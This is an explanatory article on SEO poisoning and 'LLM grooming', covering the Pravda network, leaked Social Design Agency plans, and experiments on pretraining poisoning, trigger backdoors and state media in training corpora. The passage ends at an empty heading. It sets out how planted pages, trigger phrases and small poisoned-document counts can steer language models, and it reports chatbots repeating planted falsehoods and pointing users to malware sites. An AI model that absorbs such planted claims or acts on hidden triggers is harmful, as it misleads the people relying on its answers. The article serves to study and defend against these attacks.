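# From SEO Poisoning to "LLM Grooming": Manipulating the Web Data That Language Models Learn From and Search

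## How planted web pages reach search engines and language models

SEO poisoning is the manipulation of search rankings so that deceptive or malicious pages appear high in the results. The name comes from search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making a website easier for search engines to find and rank. LLM grooming is a newer practice: publishing web content intended to make large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from it or look it up and then repeat its claims. The term comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report on the Pravda network, which is a group of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages.

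Web text can enter a chatbot's answer in two ways. Before release, developers train the model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. After release, many chatbots also search the web while answering and use the results. These searches have most of the weaknesses that people have exploited in ordinary web search for decades.

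### How search engines rank pages, and how people cheat

Google Search works in three stages, and many pages don't make it through all of them. In crawling, automated programs download pages. The web has no central register, so crawlers find new pages mainly by following links from pages they already know or by reading lists that site owners submit. In indexing, Google analyses each page, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent the group and stores the results in a large database. In serving, software matches a user's query against that database and orders the results by hundreds of factors, including the user's location and language.

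A page's position in search results matters because few people look far down the list. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) reported in *Data Voids* that fewer than 3% of queries on Microsoft's Bing led anyone past the first page.

Ranking software cannot check whether a page is true, so it relies on signals that usually accompany useful pages, and spammers fake those signals. Search engines have long counted a link from one site to another as a kind of recommendation, so spammers build link farms, sets of sites that exist mainly to link to each other and to a client. Keyword stuffing fills a page with the words people search for. Cloaking shows the crawler one page and the human visitor another. In Google's example, a site shows the search engine a page about travel destinations and shows visitors a page about discount drugs. Spammers also publish thousands of pages, each aimed at a slightly different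 query, because only a few need to rank. Google calls this scaled content abuse, and its examples include copying other sites' feeds and running the copies through translation software, which is close to what the Pravda network does.

Security researchers use the term "SEO poisoning" for schemes that lure people to malware or fraud. In mid-January 2026 Microsoft identified a campaign by a criminal group that it tracks as Storm-2561. People looking for software that connects staff to an employer's network searched for phrases such as "Pulse VPN download" and found lookalike sites at the top of the results. The fake program they downloaded asked for their password and sent it to the attackers. It then displayed an error message and directed them to the genuine software, so if that worked, they had little reason to suspect the first download.

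Propaganda may reach searchers even if they don't click on a result. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for before. As Golebiewski and boyd recount, people on Twitter and Reddit set out to tie the town, and then the gunman's name, to "Antifa", the militant anti-fascist movement. Within hours they had influenced the first page of results and the search box's automatic suggestions. A *Newsweek* headline attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but the results page cut the headline off before the attribution. A searcher could therefore see the false claim under a mainstream magazine's name without opening the article.

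Search companies have responded mostly by demoting pages. Google looks for violations with automated systems and some human review, and sites that break its rules may rank lower or be left out of the results. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) added policies against scaled content abuse, buying expired web addresses to exploit their reputation, and placing third-party pages on a well-ranked host. PPC Land (2026) reported that Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies also cover the AI-written answers in its search results. Most of these policies target manipulative techniques rather than false claims, so a single false page that uses no such techniques may break none of them.

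### Data voids

The Sutherland Springs rumour spread easily because few other pages competed with it in search results. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, coined the term "data void" for search terms on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. In 2018 a search for it returned mostly pages that weather and directory services generate for every town in the country. Anyone could have reached the first page of results by building a website and optimising it a little. A manipulator would then have to get people to search for the name, for instance by mentioning it on talk radio or adding it to Wikipedia.

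Some data voids open with breaking news and close within hours or days, while others last for years. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015, wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and landed on the site of a white supremacist group. Few people outside that movement made pages using the phrase. Press coverage of the murders later made the results more varied, and white nationalists moved on to a new phrase. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that deleting bad pages helps much, because new ones surface until someone writes something better.

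### One false claim, two routes

Suppose someone publishes a page claiming that the footbridge in Velmora, an invented town, collapsed in 2021 because the mayor had sold its steel. Nobody else has written about the bridge, and the page gets five visitors a month.

On the training route, a crawler must first collect the page. Many training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that covers only part of the web, and a page with no links pointing to it may never enter. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found planted content from the Pravda network in Common Crawl. Extraction software then strips away menus, adverts and code and keeps what looks like the main text. Next, developers commonly discard text that scores badly on automated measures of quality, pages from blocked sites, and near-copies of text they already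 hold. Outsiders can rarely tell which filters a company applies. The American Sunlight Project called the methods "notoriously opaque" and could not establish whether developers would remove duplicates of the kind the Pravda network produces.

If the Velmora page gets through, it is a few hundred words among trillions. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next piece of text, and users may be unable to retrieve anything from a passage that appears only once. Repeating the claim in varied wording makes it more likely that the model will retain it. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and answer questions, which can change whether it states a claim, hedges it or declines to answer. The attack succeeds only if the tuned model still repeats the claim when someone asks in ordinary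 words why the bridge fell.

The retrieval route does not change the model's weights. A search engine first has to index the page. When a user asks about the bridge, the chatbot has to run a search, and the page has to rank for the query, which it probably will because it has no competitors. The system must then select the page and copy some of its text into the model's input. Finally, the model has to treat that text as reliable instead of ignoring it or marking it as unsupported.

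In early 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, planted a false article on a personal website with little traffic. As Germain describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the article ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain as saying that the trick failed on Claude and that the other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed for a while to treat it as more serious.

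A Business Insider reporter then published a rival ranking but could not displace Germain. Germain guesses that this was because the BBC's own story and several blog posts had by then repeated the original claim, even while calling it false. His demonstration used one silly question and did not count how often each chatbot failed. It does show that a planted claim can get from a web page into a chatbot's answer when no other pages cover the topic.

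The two routes differ in ways that matter both to a propagandist and to anyone trying to catch one.

| | Training route | Retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months: the text waits for a crawl, a training run and a release | Hours to days |
| Persistence | Can last as long as the model stays in use, even if the page disappears | Ends when the page leaves the index or better pages outrank it |
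| Who can remove the text | The developer, by filtering before training; afterwards, only retraining or further tuning can weaken what the model learned | The page's owner or host, the search company, or the chatbot's developer |
| What an outsider can observe | Public archives such as Common Crawl, but seldom the final dataset | The links a chatbot cites, when it shows them |

Blocking one site does little against a claim that dozens of others carry. Sadeghi, an editor at the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, notes in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and takes its stories from other outlets anyway. Sadeghi adds that claims arriving by either route are hard to track because chatbot answers appear in private conversations, which leave researchers no posts to flag or engagement figures to count. Researchers have to question the chatbots themselves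 and guess what real users ask.

### What "LLM grooming" covers

The American Sunlight Project described LLM grooming as the "intentional, malign placement of content for mass integration into LLMs". Ordinary optimisation is meant to make a page visible, whereas grooming is meant to make software built on LLMs "more likely to reproduce a certain narrative or worldview". Because the definition depends on intent, a campaign can count as grooming even if none of its text ever reaches a model. A chatbot can also repeat propaganda that was not written to influence chatbots.

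LLM grooming overlaps with data poisoning, which means adding material to a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. The American Sunlight Project considered grooming similar to data poisoning but "much more covert". *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study of four chatbots, classes grooming as a form of data poisoning, but also mentions claims planted for the search engines that chatbots use. Only the training route fits that label, because a page that reaches a chatbot through live search does so without changing the training data. Data poisoning also includes attacks unrelated to propaganda, such as planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

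Many search spam techniques also help planted pages reach language models. Publishing more pages gives crawlers more to collect and search engines more to return. Exact copies help less, because Google groups similar pages and dataset builders often delete duplicates, but translated or reworded copies are harder to match. Links between sites help crawlers find pages and can raise their ranking.

Exploiting data voids, which are topics that few web pages cover, may be the most useful tactic carried over from search manipulation to language models. Sadeghi describes a case from January 2025, when Russian state media claimed that a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Until then, the name had been associated online with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so almost no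 other pages competed with the false story, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. Researchers disagree about how many such errors come from data voids alone and how many from deliberate grooming.

Traditional SEO poisoning works only when a person sees the result and, for fraud, clicks on it. A page meant for language models can work even if it is ugly, barely navigable and almost unvisited, so low traffic is poor evidence that a grooming campaign has failed.

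A list of search results shows where each claim comes from, so a reader who finds Germain's hot dog title on Germain's own website has an obvious reason to doubt it. A chatbot may restate the same claim in its own words as part of a single answer. It sometimes adds a link, but Germain says people click such links less than they once clicked search results. But a model can also flag a doubtful source or leave it out, which a list of links does not do.

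Fraudsters may already be gaining from the shift. Microsoft (2026) linked more than 150 malicious domains to a campaign that disguised malware as popular PC utilities. In April 2026 it saw reports that chatbots had given links to the attackers' sites to users who asked where to download these utilities. Traffic records also suggested this. Microsoft cautioned that its example did not indicate a systemic problem with any one AI service.

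Press accounts often say "training data" when the evidence concerns retrieval. Schneier used the phrase in the title of a post about the hot dog test, but a chatbot that repeats a claim within a day of its publication has almost certainly found it through live search. The American Sunlight Project's press release warned that Pravda content was probably flooding training data. The Decoder reported NewsGuard's March 2025 test of ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and explained LLM grooming as the manipulation of training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cited NewsGuard's results to support its assertion that Pravda content enters the training data of major chatbots. But NewsGuard recorded only what the chatbots answered. According to Sadeghi, the chatbots often cited Pravda articles directly, which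 suggests live search, although the models could also have learned the same claims in training. Telling the two apart requires a test with web search switched off, and preferably a model whose training data researchers can inspect.

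## What case reports and leaked documents show about the campaigns

Much of the public evidence on LLM grooming concerns the Pravda network. The first detailed description was *Portal Kombat* (2024), by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. VIGINUM began with one French-language site and found 192 others on the same infrastructure.

### The Pravda network since 2013

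VIGINUM sorted the 193 sites into three generations. The oldest 147, dating from as early as 2013, carry mostly local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 appeared between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and address Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. From June 2023 the operators added five sites for Western readers, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. These have "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names. Researchers usually call these five and their successors the Pravda network, and the whole system Portal Kombat.

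The sites publish only material that software copies from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates where necessary. One French article mistranslated the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as the word for "column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in under three months of 2023 and averaged about 31,000 visits each that November.

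VIGINUM found that the French site appeared near the top of results for narrow queries tied to current events, where fewer pages compete, but not for broad queries such as "Russia War".

In a second report that month, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea that also sells search optimisation. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for a client but could not identify the client.

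The network kept growing after it was exposed, as the European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* confirmed a few weeks later. Before the European elections of June 2024, the network launched sites aimed at almost every EU country. By early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025).

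The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, but the Pravda network's sites kept publishing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counted more than 150 of them, in over eighty languages. In February 2026, twenty of them posted a story claiming that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the front was in a "catastrophic" state. The story came from a local Belgian entertainment radio station, and DFRLab concluded that the call probably never took place.

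Few people visit the sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. It also found that the sites' homepages linked to 67 Telegram channels, with a median of eight subscribers.

### How much the network publishes

In a report of 26 February 2025, the American Sunlight Project examined 108 new domains and subdomains, which brought the known total to 182. Many of these redirect to one another, so the organization counted 97 distinct sites. This is one reason published figures for the network's size differ so much.

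To estimate output, the researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours, on dates between 21 January and 4 February 2025. The ten sites published 2,134 articles, a mean of 213.4 per site. The researchers reported multiplying this mean by 97 to get 20,273, but the correct product is about 20,700. Their figure matches 95 sites. Either total works out to between 3.7 and 3.8 million articles a year, which the researchers reported as "more than 3.6 million".

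The small sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, while the Guinea-Bissau site supplied three. Without the Serbian site, the annual estimate falls to about 2 million. But the sample did not include the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The American Sunlight Project therefore thought its estimate was too low.

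The figure of 3.6 million articles is an annual rate projected from two weeks in early 2025, and the American Sunlight Project's press release gave it as "at least 3 million articles" annually. Others soon reported it as a count for 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, gave the figure as "3,600,000 articles in 2024". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* attributed the same claim to the American Sunlight Project, and the Alliance for Securing Democracy repeated it.

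Direct counts make the claim of 3.6 million articles in 2024 very hard to believe. In April 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, released a dataset drawn from the sites' web interface. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* put the total at more than 3.7 million articles since the summer of 2023. If 3.6 million of those dated from 2024, only about 100,000 would remain for the rest of the period, and VIGINUM had already counted more than that in the summer of 2023. Sensika's *The Data Behind the Russian “Pravda” Disinformation Network* examined 643,601 articles from three months, December 2024 to March 2025.

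Daily figures from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, also suggest a lower total for 2024. According to the news site Pulse-Z, ISD found about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025. Six thousand a day would make about 2.2 million for 2024.

ISD's *Link by link* (2025) gave a running total of more than 5.8 million articles in November. DFRLab had reported 3.7 million in April. If the two totals cover the same sites and years, the difference implies roughly 10,000 articles a day between those months. The American Sunlight Project's rate therefore looks about right for 2025, though not for 2024, and 23,000 a day was probably a peak.

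### Links from Wikipedia and news sites

Links from other sites help the network's pages get crawled and ranked. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with CheckFirst in March 2025, found 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Such links can launder propaganda when Wikipedia cites what looks like an ordinary news site for a story that came from a sanctioned broadcaster. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text.

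The count does not show who added the links or why, so the network's operators may not have placed them. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links and Ukrainian Wikipedia 580, against 133 in English. Wikipedia pages linked most often to Crimea News, which dates from 2013. VIGINUM described the network's oldest sites as largely apolitical, with much coverage of sport, festivals and local institutions, so many editors may have wanted a source for a local fact. DFRLab, however, read overlaps between languages as a sign of coordination.

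VIGINUM traced one suspicious case. In December 2023, a user added two articles from the network's French site to a day-old French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea. Both articles came from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

News and opinion sites have linked to the network too. ISD found 919 outside sites that did so between July 2024 and July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that publish in English. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source, and only 3% identified it as part of a Russia-aligned operation. Most were on commentary sites, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* were among the outlets that treated it as credible. ISD warns that linking to a page can raise its search ranking even when the writer is refuting it.

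### Is the network meant for machines?

The evidence that the network's operators are targeting language models comes mainly from the sites themselves. The American Sunlight Project found that they had no search function, pictures and text overlapped, and scrolling sometimes failed. Mistranslations, such as "BRIKS" for the BRICS group of countries, were left uncorrected. The operators made no visible effort to attract readers, though other Russian outlets such as RT have polished websites. The network kept adding near-identical pages, including English versions of sites in other languages. The researchers concluded that its most likely intended audience was "not human users, but automated ones".

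They also considered two other explanations, and thought all three could be true at once. One was saturation, which means publishing so much that people, news sites and encyclopedias eventually come across it. The other relied on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before, which may be stronger when a claim seems to come from several sources.

Cheap automation also tends to produce poor websites. If TigerWeb has a client who pays by volume, it has little reason to fix the scrolling. The sites also give banned Russian outlets a way around EU sanctions, a purpose that doesn't involve chatbots.

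The American Sunlight Project's argument from timing is also weak. It dated the network's creation to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But VIGINUM found that the sites launched for Ukrainian cities in 2022 worked in much the same way, and ChatGPT did not come out until late that year. The operators may have started targeting language models later, but they did not design the method for that purpose.

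DFRLab went further in 2026 and said the network was "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain language models. It pointed out that the sites give crawlers a full list of their pages, which helps explain why many have reached Common Crawl. Ordinary websites provide the same lists for search engines, so the lists do not show that the operators were targeting language models.

In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez quote the remark and treat their own test of chatbots as confirmation of it, but their account doesn't show that Dougan operates the Pravda network. NewsGuard has linked him to a separate group of 167 sites that pose as local American newspapers, with names such as the *Chicago Chronicle*.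 The speech is good evidence that someone was promoting the idea to Russian officials by early 2025, though we can infer little from it about TigerWeb's plans.

### The Social Design Agency files

The most direct evidence of intent comes from a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg article published in June, describes 73 leaked files from the agency, dated between May 2023 and April 2026. An Armenian outlet, Fact Investigation Platform, had reported on some of them first. The files set out plans to influence both people and chatbots through reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks.

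One proposal, dated two months before Armenia's election of 7 June 2026, was for a site "cloned" from Wikipedia that would include invented crimes attributed to a leading politician. Editors would watch which pages drew the most readers and insert their own narratives into those pages. The agency forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months, so it wanted to reach people as well as machines.

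A plan for Germany, dated 15 January, listed 200,000 web pages as already created. Its monthly targets were to edit 100 articles for search engines and to use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. An outside agency cannot run an AI company's training process, so "train" may have meant publishing pages for chatbots to find, or pasting articles into conversations with them, though pasting would not normally change what other users see.

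Most of the files carry no agency logo, so Baker and Bengani had to establish that they were genuine. European officials and researchers told them that the content and style matched Social Design Agency documents made public in 2024. The reporters also checked historical records of the domain name system, which links website names to numerical addresses. These confirmed that 42 websites shown in screenshots of the operation's publishing software had existed. Almost all had used the same Russia-based address, which also appears in the files. That match would be difficult to forge, but it does not verify every claim in the plans. For example, the German plan's figure of 200,000 pages is hard to check because the plan did not name its websites.

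The files do not show what the Pravda network is for. VIGINUM tied the network to TigerWeb, and the strongest link it found to the Social Design Agency was indirect. Automated accounts from Doppelgänger, a campaign of fake news sites that the US government has attributed to the agency, shared six Pravda articles on X. This could reflect cooperation, or the articles may just have suited Doppelgänger's purposes.

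Even for the Social Design Agency, the files contain plans and reports to backers, not results. Baker and Bengani describe an operation run like a Western consulting firm, with performance targets and case studies. In one chat from July 2024, a person they identify as the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova was "still waiting for the go-ahead" from someone who appears to be the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. An agency that depends on such approvals has good reason to promise a lot and to report whatever is easy to count. Counts of pages created and articles edited measure the agency's activity, not whether a search engine indexed the pages or any chatbot changed its answers.

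Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January 2026, which their hosting company had recently suspended. The prime minister, whom Russian operators had targeted with false stories, then won the election decisively. The sites may still have influenced chatbots, since a chatbot can repeat a false story without changing many votes.

### A campaign that discloses its funder

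Israel, like Russia, has been linked to this kind of publishing. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Israel pays for and the American advertising firm Piro runs. When the article appeared in August 2026, the institute had published more than 100 articles in less than a month. Each headline is a question someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" Gault ran three of the institute's articles through an AI-detection tool, which classed everything except the bibliographies as machine-written.

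The site also has an llms.txt file, meant to make websites easier for language models to read. Ordinary companies use such files too, so Piro's own advertising is better evidence of intent. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization" and describes its two audiences on its website as "the engine that recommends you, and the person who believes it".

Unlike the Russian campaigns, the institute discloses who is behind it. A notice at the foot of every page names the firm that distributes the material, and the institute says each report is filed with the US Justice Department. However, someone who gets an article's argument from a chatbot may never see the notice.

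## What experiments and corpus audits show about training and retrieval

Because outsiders cannot insert text into a commercial model's training data and measure the effect, they have to use less direct methods. They can train small models on deliberately contaminated text, which can establish cause and effect, but only in models much smaller than the ones most people use. They can also search public collections of web text for known propaganda, though these audits rarely reveal which of it an AI company kept in its training data.

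### The 250-document result

Two earlier studies made the threat look practical. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, described how an outsider could get text into well-known datasets, such as by buying expired web addresses that a dataset still listed or editing Wikipedia just before someone archived it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, tested whether planted text still affects a model after it has been tuned into a chatbot.

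The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), poisoning 0.1% of the data in each run. One of their four attacks, which needed no trigger, used documents that favoured one product in each of 50 comparisons and gave the false answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether California is larger than Texas. After tuning, the models still tended to favour the planted answers. But 0.1% is a lot of text, a billion tokens in every trillion. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, which still worked after tuning when just 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

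Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models are therefore not harder to poison, even though they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

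The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The affected models produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

This result doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant propaganda in a very large model, although DFRLab cites it as evidence that 250 malicious documents can compromise such models' answers. Clean text failed to dilute the backdoor because almost none of it was related to the trigger. Gibberish followed the trigger wherever it appeared, so the model had only one pattern to learn. But many pages contradict a disputed claim about the war in Ukraine, and a larger dataset will usually contain more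 of them. A propagandist also needs the claim to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a secret phrase.

An obscure claim, like the one about the footbridge in Velmora, is closer to the backdoor because no other page contradicts it. The result makes it more plausible that a few hundred documents could teach a model such a claim, but Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims.

Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex backdoors need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests they may. In a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005% produced a backdoor that worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after tuning. The lower rate amounts to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. However, they measured their gibberish backdoor before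 any tuning, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

### From a comment section to a trained model

Many ordinary websites let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in a training dataset, then measures how such comments affect a model.

They posted nothing on real websites. Instead they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the results through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three sets of filters, for format, language and quality, then passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%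 of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible if the posting is automated.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text, adding passages that favoured one company over a rival (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna). They then tuned each model on clean instructions and checked which company it favoured in comparisons it had not seen. Unpoisoned models split roughly evenly between the two companies. The table shows how many percentage points more often poisoned models favoured the company that the added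 passages favoured.

| Share of training tokens poisoned | 65 million parameters, base | 65 million, tuned | 1.3 billion parameters, base | 1.3 billion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the largest base model favoured the planted company 19.0 points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 points, which could be noise because Graf and colleagues had only 20 unseen comparisons for each pair of companies. Removing the question-and-answer labels made the planted text look more natural, and the gap in the tuned model then disappeared.

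Tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. If that trend continued, commercial models would be hard to influence this way, but models with 1.3 billion parameters are far too small to show whether it would. Zhang and colleagues tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters with a different recipe and still found a consistent bias, so the recipe may matter as much as the size.

An attacker would also struggle to reach the higher doses through comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a dose of 0.1% is 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments of the tested length. At a success rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 800 million pages. Even the lowest dose would require trying about 8 million.

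The 0.13% comes from a single filtering pipeline, and an AI company's filters could be stricter or looser. It also rests on the assumption that every page with comments is open to new ones, although many sites moderate comments or block automated posting. A preference between two car makers is probably easier to shift than a view on a heavily covered war, because the clean models had no strong preference between the car makers.

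### Propaganda in Common Crawl

DFRLab's audit of April 2026 searched Common Crawl for real propaganda. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it before any filtering. They also cover many different stories, whereas each of Graf's poisoned models was trained on one preference stated repeatedly.

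DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, had been trained on propaganda by entering the openings of articles and checking whether the model continued them word for word. The model almost exactly reproduced the continuation of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce text from RRN, a site in the Doppelgänger campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

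DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media under other names. Many of its pages display their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl does not run scripts, so it saved those pages without their text. For the same reason, Graf and colleagues ruled out automated adverts as a way into training data. Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not depend on scripts, and Llama reproduced almost word for word one that promoted a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War.

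This method can't yet test the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles after that. DFRLab nevertheless concluded that the archived pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

The evidence is much weaker than that. RRN had a quarter as many archived pages, and DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. This doesn't prove that RRN was missing from Meta's training data, since models can't recite most of what they train on, but it doesn't support the idea that a large number of archived pages is enough. Given the RT result, the model almost certainly trained on the article or copies of it. But a base model will continue almost any text, true or false, and DFRLab did not ask a tuned chatbot whether the laboratories existed.

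The experiments suggest that further training can weaken the effects of harmful text already in a model's weights, although DFRLab also wrote that a full retrain is the only fix. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In Graf's larger models, ordinary tuning removed most of the planted preference. Such repairs can be incomplete, though. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes training models on false posts collected from Facebook and then correcting the models. In some cases the corrected models gave the right factual answer but still made poor decisions that depended on it.

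### State media in training data

Training datasets contain far more openly published state media than Pravda network content. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a family of filtered datasets made from Common Crawl, for state media websites and extracted 118 million articles.

In English, these outlets supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. Their share was much higher in some languages with little text on the web, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. These figures include independent public broadcasters, which account for all the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, for example. In Uyghur, outlets under government editorial control supplied 58.5% of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. Some of these outlets may not be Chinese, because the database that Li and colleagues used also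 puts the US agency that oversees Radio Free Asia in this category.

The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to publishers blocking crawlers, which sharply reduced the number of pages from independent broadcasters. Publishers who try to keep their work out of AI training may therefore be increasing the share of training data that comes from governments that want their content included.

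A search by website misses propaganda that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead searched for text from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They looked for long matching passages in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, another dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and found them in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

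They then gave extra training to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, followed by standard tuning in English. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web text had weaker effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy.

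In this case, the slant survived tuning. One likely reason is that the scripted articles were concentrated in one block, not scattered through a huge dataset. Another is that the tuning was in English and the test questions were in Chinese. A full replication used the newer Llama 3.1, but Waight and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely these experiments resemble commercial training.

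Commercial models showed signs of the same material and could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from the state's articles. Their answers also tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote most of this material to influence human readers, so it doesn't count as LLM grooming. But this case is the best evidence available that political messaging can affect a model through training. It also suggests that such an effect is more likely when there is a very large volume of text, with consistent wording, in a language with few competing sources. The Pravda network has the volume, but its English text competes with many other sources.

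### What a model does with state media it retrieves

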